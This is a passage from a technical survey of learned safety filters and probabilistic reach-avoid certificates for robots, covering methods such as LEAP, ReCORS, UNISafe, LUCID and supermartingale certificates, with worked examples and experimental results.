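| Hovering | 2 m | 0 m/s | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| Flying away | 0.5 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 3 m/s |

The worst-case margin can never exceed the present distance, so it ranks the hovering drone as safer. LEAP ranks the other drone as safer because crashing it takes a larger gust. The smallest sudden gust that can crash the hovering drone sends it towards the wall at 2 m/s, because the rotors need exactly 2 metres to stop it from that speed. To crash the other drone, a gust must cancel its speed of 2 m/s and then add 1 m/s in the opposite direction, a total change of 3 m/s.

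So and colleagues make a similar comparison for a car near a round obstacle, using a clearance value that assumes no disturbance. Clearance depends mainly on the distance to the obstacle. LEAP is highest when the car has passed the obstacle and is driving away, because only a large steering disturbance could turn it back toward the obstacle.

The two values also suit different disturbances. A limit on force allows the adversary to push at full strength forever, however brief the real gusts are. LEAP supports a guarantee based on total effort. If a state's value is at least D, no disturbance with a total effort below D can make the fallback fail. A very strong but short gust can fit within this budget, while a light, steady wind eventually exceeds it, even if the rotors could cancel that wind indefinitely.

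To approximate LEAP, So and colleagues train an adversary with ordinary reinforcement learning, which works because efforts add up like rewards. They then train the fallback to maximize the required effort and train the adversary again against the final fallback. One round was enough in their experiments. The guarantee applies only to the exact value. If the adversary misses the attack that needs the least effort, a state looks safer than it is, as can also happen with a weak opponent in ISAACS.

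They tested LEAP on a simulated robot crossing a crowd of five faster agents, some of which briefly swerved towards it. LEAP balanced avoiding collisions with reaching the far side better than an ISAACS filter did at any force limit they tried. The ISAACS filter gave the robot too little protection at low limits and stopped it from making progress at high ones.

In a hardware test, a Go2 had to visit four points while a small drone turned towards it at random. LEAP did best over the 30-second runs, followed by the ISAACS filter. Both filters used a simplified model in which the robot only drives forward and turns, so the test measured collision avoidance, not the ability to stay upright when pulled.

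## Robots with unknown dynamics and disturbance bounds learned from data

MAGICS trained its walking robot against pulls of up to 50 newtons, a limit its designers chose. Often nobody can specify such a limit for effects like air drag or a tyre's changing grip, and data from the robot may be the only source of information about them.

### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, estimated the disturbance on a quadrotor from its own flights. They wrote the motion as

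dx/dt = h(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where h and g are known and d(x) is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. Subtracting the model's prediction from the measured motion leaves a residual, which is a noisy measurement of d at that state.

A Gaussian process uses these residuals to estimate the disturbance at every state, including states the drone has never visited. It assumes that similar states have similar disturbances, and gives a mean and a standard deviation σ at each state. σ is small near the data and grows with distance from it. Akametalu and colleagues used the mean plus or minus 2σ as the disturbance bound, which should contain the true value at any one state about 95% of the time. They then recomputed the safe set on a grid.

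An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the bound matters. A drone descends at 2 m/s, and its rotors can decelerate it at up to 4 m/s². An unmodelled downward disturbance cancels 1 m/s² of this, so the drone needs 0.67 metres to stop. A safety filter given only the bound starts braking at the height in the table.

| Assumed bound | Origin of the bound | Braking starts at | Outcome |
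|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | Cautious guess | 2.00 m | Stops 1.33 m above the floor |
| 1.5 m/s² | Estimated mean of 0.9 plus 2σ, with σ = 0.3 | 0.80 m | Stops 0.13 m above the floor |
| 0.3 m/s² | A tenth of the cautious guess | 0.54 m | Hits the floor at 0.87 m/s |

If the ceiling is 2.3 metres high, the cautious bound allows this descent speed only in the top 0.3 metres, while the estimated bound allows it in the top 1.5 metres. The smallest bound gives the largest safe set, but some states in that set lead to a crash.

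The safety guarantee requires the disturbance bound to hold everywhere on the safe set's boundary, so a 95% bound at each state gives less than 95% confidence in the whole set. If the errors at 20 boundary states were independent, all 20 bounds would hold only about 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, which raises this probability but still leaves it below 95%.

Akametalu and colleagues therefore check the bound during flight. A new residual scores 1 at the centre of the predicted interval, 0 at its edge and below 0 outside it. When the score drops to 0.1, the filter raises its threshold from zero to the safety value of the current state, which shrinks the safe set. The drone provably stays safe if the bound is correct on the boundary of at least one of the nested sets between the original safe set and the shrunken one. A standard filter needs the bound to be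 correct on the boundary of the original set.

In a test of this method, a real quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres high while following a path designed to take it out of that range. The first flight used a conservative bound and was safe. A Gaussian process trained on data from that flight gave a bound that was too optimistic in some states. Five seconds into the second flight, the check detected the problem and shrank the safe set, then shrank it several more times before the flight ended safely. The next safe set, computed with the new data, was between the first two in size.

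In another experiment, the initial bound was ten times smaller than the cautious one. Without the check, the drone hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the safest state in its current model and stayed nearby until it had computed a better model. These were single flights, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't give a failure rate.

The method is also slow. Doubling the number of data points means the Gaussian process needs about eight times as much computation, and the grid limits how many coordinates the model can have. The drone's model had only three, so Akametalu and colleagues could update the safe set between flights but not continuously.

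### Errors that grow with the control

A model can also predict the effect of the controls incorrectly. If its thrust estimate can be off by 20%, the error is up to 2 m/s² when the rotors produce 10 m/s² of acceleration, and zero when they are off. A bound that depends only on the state has to allow for the 2 m/s² error even when the rotors are off.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, separate the two kinds of error:

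dx/dt = f₁(x) + d₁ + ( f₂(x) + d₂ )u.

d₁ is the error in the motion without control, and d₂ is the error in the control's effect. Several neural networks are trained on the same data to estimate both. Their average prediction is the model, and a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions is the bound.

This changes bang-bang control slightly. Suppose full right steering is expected to raise the safety value by 0.5 per second, with an error of up to 0.2. It still raises the value by at least 0.3 per second, so full right is the best choice. If the expected gain is 0.1 with the same error, steering either way could lower the safety value, and the best choice is not to steer.

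Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot and reported safe behaviour without excessive caution. They describe the spread between networks as a heuristic. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, so the true error can fall outside the bound.

Collecting the data can be dangerous. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start with one control that is known to be safe, run it repeatedly, and use the results to estimate how safe similar controls would be. They next try the most uncertain control whose probability of safety is high enough even at the lower end of its confidence interval. The method requires a system that they can reset and a known limit on how abruptly its behaviour can change.

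Their definition of safety applies to each moment separately. If 1% of runs are in the failure set at any given moment, the system is 99% safe by this definition. But if a different 1% fail at each of 100 moments, every run fails.

### Conformal reachability

A Gaussian process gives a valid bound only if its assumptions about the disturbance are right. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, avoid such assumptions by using conformal prediction, which sets error margins from a model's past errors. Their method, ReCORS, checks a finished policy as follows:

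1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the policy on the real system from random starting states. Compare each run with the path that the network predicts from the starting state alone.
3. From these errors, calculate a margin for each time step.
4. Draw new starting states, predict a path from each one, and surround every predicted state with its margin.
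5. Count the starting states for which none of these regions touches the failure set.

The margins have to hold along the whole path. One way to ensure this is to divide the tolerated failure probability among the time steps. Ma and colleagues tolerate 10% and use 1,000 calibration runs. For a path of 50 steps, each step's margin may then fail 0.2% of the time, so it is set to the second-largest error observed at that step. For paths longer than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to produce a finite margin. Ma and colleagues also tried calibrating the largest weighted error in each run, which usually gave similar results.

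If V of N starting states pass, the probability that a run is safe is at least

( V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where α is the tolerated error of the margins and δ is the risk that the N starting states are unrepresentative. The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the result is only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83. A policy with the best possible score could therefore still fail in 17% of runs. More calibration data and a smaller α would raise this limit.

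The proof assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Adding the two risks instead of multiplying the probabilities avoids the assumption. When every state passes, this lowers the guarantee only from 0.829 to 0.826, so the gap matters little for the best policies. The proof also assumes that the starting states come from the same distribution as in real use and that the robot's exact state is known, and these assumptions are harder to avoid.

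### Training a policy that is easy to verify

ReCORS also trains the policy to do well on this check. The real margins come from a sorted list and provide no gradient for training, so a second network predicts the size of the model's error for each state and action. Training then optimizes the policy jointly for high reward, small predicted errors, and error regions that stay clear of the failure set. It starts with short paths and gradually lengthens them.

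The dynamics model puts more weight on errors in coordinates with tight safety limits. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the pole may tilt by up to 0.2 radians and the cart may move up to 2.4 metres. If each limit counts as one constraint, errors in the angle get a weight of 6 and errors in the position about 1.4. In tests on two other tasks, this weighting improved verified safety.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning methods on seven simulated tasks, including driving in a lane, flying drones and a navigation task with 72 coordinates. On the cart task, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the other methods had one beyond 20 steps (one second). On the drone tasks, some of the other methods also had long guarantees, but only because their drones hovered near the start instead of going to the goal. Several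 other policies earned higher rewards than ReCORS on some tasks, but they were much less safe.

### When the policy leaves the calibration data

Conformal margins are valid only for the policy that produced the calibration runs. Suppose a car drives gently during calibration and the margin is 3 centimetres. If the car learns to corner hard in further training, the model's errors might grow to 10 centimetres, and a check that still uses the old margin would approve paths that end in a collision.

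ReCORS reduces this problem by collecting new data with the latest policy in every round of training. The final policy still needs its own calibration runs, and so does any later version. Adding a safety filter also requires recalibration because it changes where the robot goes. A Gaussian process gives some protection because its bound widens away from the data, whereas a fixed conformal margin stays the same.

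### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

In many tasks, the state is hard to describe with a list of coordinates. For example, a robot pulling a block from a Jenga tower observes the tower only through cameras. A world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how the latent state changes after each action. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise failures in the latent state, then learn a safety value from runs that the world model predicts.

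A world model's predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the training data do not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that had never entered a dangerous region during training. When they used the world model to predict a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive into the region.

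Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and the uncertainty u measures how much they disagree. If they all predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the outcome is random but familiar. If each one confidently predicts something different, u is large, which suggests that the training data were too sparse. The safety margin becomes

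min( l(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where z is the latent state, l(z) is the margin for known failures, κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The margin turns negative if the robot is in a known failure or if u exceeds ε. The safety policy therefore learns to avoid both.

Conformal prediction uses held-out runs to set the threshold ε so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. The method can't guarantee that unfamiliar situations will exceed ε, because it has no examples of them to calibrate on. In a simulated driving test, the calibrated threshold correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%.

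Seo and colleagues then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with random outcomes also counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

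UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but left many more tasks unfinished.

UNISafe was also trained on 720 runs of a real robot arm playing Jenga, of which only 90 were failures. In replays of 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures. But the method assumes that no unknown disturbance appears during use. It also judges actions by their expected outcome, so it may allow an action that usually works but occasionally knocks the tower over.

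### Learning the disturbance inside a world model

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) addresses cases where the same action can have different outcomes. In its example, a robot arm slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg correctly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The cameras can't measure the oil, and the latent state has no coordinate for it, so an engineer can't simply set a bound on it.

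A world model trained on many such runs predicts a range of outcomes. The new method, LUCID, lets an adversary choose the most harmful outcome within that range. The adversary changes the predicted distribution, subject to two limits:

- The new distribution may differ from the original by at most a set amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- The resulting latent states must resemble those in the training data.

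A divergence limit of ε gives the adversary more freedom where outcomes vary more. If the outcome is a single number that follows a normal distribution with fixed variance, the adversary can move the mean by up to √(2ε) standard deviations. With ε = 2, this is two standard deviations, which could be 2 millimetres for a predictable movement and 2 centimetres for an unpredictable one.

Conformal prediction sets both limits from held-out runs. A safety policy and the adversary then train against each other inside the world model, with the adversary learning faster, as in MAGICS.

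Seo and Bajcsy tested the limits on a simulated car that drifts unpredictably and has to avoid an obstacle. The car has only three coordinates, so they could compare the learned safe set with a grid solution.

| Limits on the adversary | Safe states classified as unsafe | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated divergence | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
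| Twice the calibrated divergence | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated divergence, without the resemblance limit | 75.9% | 0.0% |

Halving or doubling the divergence limit ruins the result, so guessing the limit would be risky. Without the resemblance limit, the adversary generates impossible events that make almost every state look dangerous.

### Blocks and fried eggs

The next test used a simulated arm that tilts one block to slide a second block onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied between runs. Without a filter, the arm's policy failed in 54% of 2,000 runs. A filter based on expected outcomes made no difference, while LUCID reduced failures to 19% and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. With a different policy, LUCID reduced failures from 42% to 24%.

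Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 of the demonstrations avoided failure in every setting, compared with 10 without a filter. LUCID reduced the overall failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34% because most of the runs it kept from failing ended with the task unfinished.

For the egg task, the world model was trained on 900 runs of a real robot arm, with different kinds of tape on the spatula to vary the friction. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. It was also used without a safety filter, to choose the best of eight action sequences proposed by another policy. This raised the success rate from 35% to 70% in 20 trials per method. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this large would occur by chance about one time in 35.

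Seo and Bajcsy calibrated the egg experiment with only 50 runs, which is too few to support an error rate below about 2%. The coverage guarantee applies to situations like those in the calibration runs, but the adversary steers the predictions towards unusual ones, and they acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee. The adversary also can't produce outcomes that the world model never learned, so LUCID would not prepare the robot for the egg sticking to the spatula if that never happened during training.

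LUCID helped even when Seo and Bajcsy fixed the blocks' physical properties. The unfiltered policy failed in 56% of runs, the filter based on expected outcomes reduced this to 39%, and LUCID reduced it to 18%. The remaining uncertainty came from the model's errors and from details the cameras could not show, such as a small difference in a block's angle.

### Errors in the estimated state

Even with a good model of its motion, a robot usually has to estimate its position from noisy measurements. A safety filter that treats this estimate as exact can react too late. A fixed safety margin helps, but it has to cover the largest error that might occur, so it is larger than necessary when the current estimate is accurate.

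*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes estimation uncertainty in the reachability problem. The robots use standard estimators such as the Kalman filter, which combines predictions with measurements and calculates how uncertain the result is. Paudel and Borquez add this uncertainty to the state, so a simple car's state grows from three coordinates to nine. DeepReach then learns the safety value.

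The disturbance now includes the surprise in each measurement, which is the difference between the sensor reading and the reading that the estimator expected. The adversary can choose any surprise of up to κ standard deviations. The failure set also grows by κ times the largest standard deviation of the estimated position. For a robot moving in a plane, a positive safety value means that it is outside the true failure set with probability at least

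1 − e^(−κ²/2),

which is 86% for κ = 2 and 99% for κ = 3.

They tested this on a simulated drone flying past a round obstacle, with 2,000 runs for each filter. The results below are for κ = 3, and a negative clearance means the drone entered the obstacle.

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | −0.08 m |
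| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.2% | 0.43 m |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 0.79 m |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 0.49 m |

The estimation-aware filter avoided every collision without keeping the drone as far away as the largest fixed margin did. It had a similar advantage for a car whose position measurements became noisier as it drove away from a radio beacon. Both filters prevented all collisions, but the fixed-margin filter intervened 49% of the time and the estimation-aware filter 29%.

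In a harder test, a pursuer with access to the true positions chased a vehicle that had to estimate them. The new filter reduced the collision rate from 25–31% to 0.1–2.5%, depending on the initial uncertainty. However, it was conservative, intervening in more than 90% of runs. Paudel and Borquez had deliberately made the sensors very noisy.

The 99% guarantee applies to each moment, not to a whole run. For the drone, the 2,000 runs without a collision are stronger evidence, because they put the failure rate at or below 0.15% with 95% confidence under the simulated conditions. Both the guarantee and the simulations depend on the estimator calculating its uncertainty correctly, which requires accurate noise levels for the sensors and the motion. If an engineer underestimates the noise, the safety margin will be too small.

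## Systems with random noise and the probability of staying safe

The estimation-aware filter cuts random noise off at a few standard deviations and then assumes the worst within that range. Noise is rarely adversarial, so a method that uses the whole distribution can restrict a machine less. Stochastic reach-avoid theory gives an exact recursion for the highest achievable probability of reaching a target without failing first, but solving it requires a grid. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that approximation errors build up at every time step, so longer horizons need larger grids.

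One approach trains a policy together with a function used to prove a lower bound on the policy's probability of success. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a trained policy and estimates its probability of success from recorded transitions.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a function W of the state that behaves this way until the machine reaches its target. Unlike the safety value, W is high where there is danger. To prove a success probability of p, it must satisfy four conditions:

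- W is at least 0 everywhere.
- W is at most 1 in every starting state.
- W is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where W is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of W one step later is at most W − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

For p = 0.95, the unsafe level is 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose we stop each run when it either enters the target or reaches a state where W is at least 20. Let q be the probability that W reaches 20 before the run enters the target. W is never negative, so its average value when the run stops is at least 20q. But W falls on average at every step, so this average cannot be higher than the starting value, which is at most 1. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, so q is at most 5%.

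W starts at 1 or less and falls by at least ε per step on average, so the expected length of a run is at most 1/ε steps. The fixed drop ε therefore ensures that every run ends with probability 1, and at least 95% of runs end in the target.

Suppose a robot starts at position 1 on a narrow ledge with positions 0 to 4 (the numbers are invented). Position 0 is a doorway, the target, and position 4 is the drop. At each step, the robot moves one position towards the doorway with probability 0.8 and slips one position towards the drop with probability 0.2.

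| Position | W | Expected W one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (doorway) | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 |
| 4 (drop) | 20 | |

The smallest decrease is 0.4, so the table is a valid certificate for 95%. The robot's true probability of success is 98.8%. Other choices of W allow an unsafe level of almost 85, which is high enough to prove a bound of nearly 98.8%. No certificate of this kind can prove 100% if there are unsafe states, because the unsafe level would have to be infinite.

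If there is no target and ε is zero, the conditions become those of a stochastic barrier function, an older certificate for safety alone. Engineers computed these functions by convex optimisation, which required the dynamics and policies to be polynomial. Žikelić and colleagues represent W as a neural network, so they need only a limit on how abruptly the motion can change between nearby states.

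### Training the policy and its certificate together

Training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. A loop then improves the policy and W together:

1. Train both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a collection of sample states.
2. Check the conditions over the whole state space, using a grid.
3. If the check succeeds, stop. The policy now has a proved probability of success.
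4. Otherwise, add the states that failed the check to the collection, make the grid finer and return to step 1.

The check has to cover the states between grid points too. For the starting and unsafe states, the computer calculates bounds on W over entire grid cells. For the expected decrease, it relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, it requires at each grid point that

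expected W one step later < W − τK, with K = L_W ( L_f (L_π + 1) + 1 ),

where L_W, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of W, the motion and the policy. The extra decrease τK covers anything that could change on the way to the next grid point.

If L_W is 20 and the other two constants are 1, K is 60. With τ = 0.001, W must then fall by more than 0.06 at each grid point. A square state space with sides of length 3 needs about nine million points at this spacing, and a cube needs 27 billion. The training loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks so that a coarser grid is enough.

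Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated systems with two coordinates each: a linear system with limited control, an inverted pendulum and a robot that has to pass between two obstacles. Within a three-hour limit, they proved success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, respectively. They also tried certifying only that the system reaches the target, then deriving a safety probability from the resulting function. This method proved probabilities of 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, but failed for the robot.

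Changing the policy during the loop also mattered. When the researchers started from barely trained policies and kept them fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three systems. When the loop could adjust the policy, it proved probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle system. It still failed for the pendulum, so the initial policy has to be reasonably good.

### Proving higher probabilities

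Requiring a higher probability of safety makes W steeper. Between a starting state and an unsafe state one unit apart, W has to rise by 19 for p = 95% and by 999,999 for p = 99.9999%. The Lipschitz constant grows accordingly, so the grid becomes infeasibly fine.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues train the network to output the logarithm of W. The logarithm has to rise by only 3.0 to certify a 95% probability of staying safe, and by 13.8 for 99.9999%. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants by accounting for how strongly each unit affects the network's output. When a grid point fails the check, they first work out whether the certificate is wrong there or the grid is too coarse. In the second case, they split only that cell.

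The table compares the original results with those Badings and colleagues got from their reimplementation of the original method and from their new method. They ran each test ten times with a limit of 30 minutes and counted it as solved if at least eight runs finished. The times exclude training the initial policy.

| System | Original result, 3-hour limit | Reimplementation, highest probability and time | Logarithmic method, time to prove 99.9999% |
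|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 99.9% in 699 s | 42 s |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 80% in 721 s | 137 s |
| Obstacles | 90.4% | 80% in 252 s | 137 s |

With three coordinates, the logarithmic method proved a safety probability of 99.9999% for a linear system in about eight minutes and 99.99% for a planar robot in about seven. With four coordinates, it proved up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. The logarithm made it possible to prove high probabilities, but systems with more coordinates remained difficult.

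### From two coordinates to ten

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) covers systems in which noise acts continuously instead of once per step. The expected rate of change of W must then be negative. The method divides the state space into cells and calculates the worst possible violation of the conditions in each cell. The training loss is the weighted sum of these violations, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold, without a separate check. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

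They measured how the method scales on a standard random process that can have any number of coordinates. The table shows the effort needed to prove a 95% probability of success.

| Coordinates | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The previous method for continuous noise ran out of memory at three coordinates.

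Kong and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together for four systems with two or three coordinates. The hardest was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to change from near-hover to forward flight. Training took about 23 hours, and the certificate proved a success probability of at least 95%. In simulation, all four policies succeeded in every run, so the true probability may be higher than the proved one.

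For larger systems, they replace the cells with random states and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, which turns the task into a linear program. With a million sampled states, this took 94 seconds for a system with ten coordinates. The result is weaker because the proof of success requires the conditions to hold everywhere, while this method shows, with near certainty, only that they fail in at most 0.013% of the state space. As with Lin and Bansal's certificates, these exceptions may lie close together. If they are on the machine's route, the certificate proves nothing about the machine's chance of success.

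### Estimating success from transitions

Fontanari and colleagues need neither a grid nor equations of motion. They run a fixed policy in a simulator, or on a real machine, and store each pair of successive states x and x′. A neural network P(x) then learns the probability that the policy will succeed from state x. Its training target is

- 0 if x is in the failure set;
- 1 if x is in the target set;
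- P(x′), the network's own estimate for the next state, in all other cases.

A single pair gives a noisy target, because x′ depends on chance. Over many pairs from similar states, the squared-error loss pulls P(x) towards the average target, so the network learns a probability without being given the noise distribution. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the estimates P(x′), which makes training more stable.

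The ledge robot has three undecided states, positions 1, 2 and 3. Suppose all three estimates start at 0.5, and each round of training uses enough transitions to average out the noise. In the first round, the robot moves from position 1 to the doorway in 80% of the transitions and to position 2 in the rest, so the new estimate for position 1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. For position 3, the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

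| Round | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Limit | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.753 |

Information spreads inwards from the two ends. The estimate at position 2 doesn't change in the first round, because both of its neighbours still have the initial estimate. A rollout that stops before reaching either end is still useful, because the estimate at its last state stands in for the rest of the run.

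The method assumes that every run eventually reaches the target or fails. Otherwise, its equation, like the undiscounted safety recursion, can have several solutions. For example, if a robot can get stuck in a corner forever, its true probability of success from there is zero, but training might converge to an estimate of 0.9.

### Survival without an end

Without a target, success means surviving forever, and the probability of that is often zero. Suppose the ledge robot has to patrol the ledge indefinitely. At position 0 it now stays there with probability 0.8 and slips to position 1 with probability 0.2. Like the drone in the gust example, it will eventually have enough bad steps in a row to fail.

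Starting from position 1, the patrolling robot lasts 555 steps on average, but its probability of surviving forever is zero from every position. That probability therefore cannot be used to compare states, even though the robot has a 20% chance of falling at the next step from position 3 and no chance from position 1. A stochastic barrier function does not help either, because it would be used to prove a positive probability of permanent safety, and here that probability is zero.

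One remedy is to bound the probability of failure over a limited number of steps. If W starts at 1 or less and rises by at most c per step on average, the probability that it reaches an unsafe level L within K steps is at most (1 + cK)/L. With c = 0.01 and L = 200, the probability of failure within 900 steps is at most 10/200, or 5%.

A target set removes the problem because the task ends when the robot reaches the doorway. The three positions then have clearly different chances of success, but these chances don't include whether the robot can stay safe after it arrives.

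The problem also affects safety critics, networks that estimate the risk of future failure so that a policy can avoid dangerous actions while it learns a task. Fontanari and colleagues discuss Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), a method from 2020 whose critic has no target set. SQRL uses a limited horizon and a discount factor to give late failures less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall that is sure to happen 500 steps ahead counts as a risk of 0.7%. The critic can therefore detect immediate danger, but its output is not the probability of failure.

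SQRL's critic also estimates the risk of a policy that the critic itself restricts. Early in training, its risk estimates were far too pessimistic. Calculating the training targets for the unrestricted policy and keeping a separate store of recent data corrected this.

To test what happens without discounting, Fontanari and colleagues trained a network only on failures, using Hopper, a standard simulated one-legged robot. The network classified every state as unsafe, although the robot had at least a 99% chance of staying up for 500 steps from about 24% of the test states. The only fixed number in the training data was the zero for a fall, so nothing pushed the estimates upwards. This result does not rule out all critics without a target, because a network that also received the remaining time as an input could be trained towards a value of 1 when time runs out, which would supply the missing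 upward signal.

### Comparison with worst-case reachability

Fontanari and colleagues compared their estimates with Lipschitz-continuous reachability learning, the worst-case method that Li and colleagues developed for the drone race. On a one-dimensional problem, they allowed noise up to four times as strong as the control. According to the worst-case method, the system could not reach the target from any state outside it. Their probabilistic method gave a high probability of success in a much larger region, because the noise was usually far below its maximum.

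For two larger problems, they established the true answer by running 4,000 rollouts from each of 1,000 states and checking whether the probability of success was at least 99%. This many rollouts determines a 99% success rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and fewer than 4.5% of the states were too close to the threshold to classify. A missed alarm is a state that a method wrongly accepts, and a false alarm is one that it wrongly rejects.

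In the drone race, which has 12 coordinates, the other drone's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 2 m/s², 20 times the limit in the original test. Both methods evaluated the policy from the worst-case training. The probabilistic method had far fewer missed alarms and somewhat fewer false alarms in three training runs. Raising the worst-case method's threshold above 0.1 reduced its missed alarms to a similar level but pushed its false alarms above 6%.

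Hopper, which also has 12 coordinates, had to reach a line up to 60 metres away without falling while random disturbances changed its velocity by up to 0.15 m/s. Learning a policy for Hopper was difficult with the worst-case method, so both methods evaluated a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The probabilistic method's false-alarm rate was close to zero. The worst-case method's median rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher, although the two methods were almost equal in their best training runs.

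The false alarms arise partly because the two kinds of method define safety differently. A worst-case method should reject a state if any allowed disturbance makes the robot fail, even if the robot succeeds from that state 99.5% of the time. The missed alarms are a more serious problem, because a correct worst-case method would be more cautious than a probabilistic one. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the learned adversary was too weak, which can also happen with ISAACS.

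The probabilistic method took 2.8 hours for the drones and 8.5 hours for Hopper, compared with 53 minutes and 6 minutes for the worst-case method. More time did not improve the worst-case result for Hopper.

The researchers then used the estimates in a safety filter. A fast policy trained without disturbances controlled Hopper until the predicted probability of success at the next step fell below 99%, when a more careful backup policy took over. The robot had to travel 6 metres. The table shows average success rates over 11 sets of 100 runs.

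| Largest disturbance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 m/s | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1% | 91.0% |

Even at 0.15 m/s, the largest disturbance the network had trained on, 2.8% of the filtered runs failed, nearly three times the 1% expected from the threshold. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which came from the backup policy and poorly covered the states that the fast policy reached.

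### A proof from a model or an estimate from samples

The ledge robot's exact failure probabilities at positions 1 to 4 are 3/255, 15/255, 63/255 and 1. Dividing them all by the first gives 1, 5, 21 and 85, the limit that certificates for this robot can approach. An accurate estimate of the success probability would therefore be a good starting point for a proof.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove a similar connection for policies that complete their task with probability 1. With a suitable reward, subtracting the policy's ordinary value function from a constant gives a valid certificate. They confirmed this on a small grid world. The result does not yet cover policies that only need to complete the task with a lower probability, such as 95%, and a value function learned from samples would still have to pass a check against a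 model.

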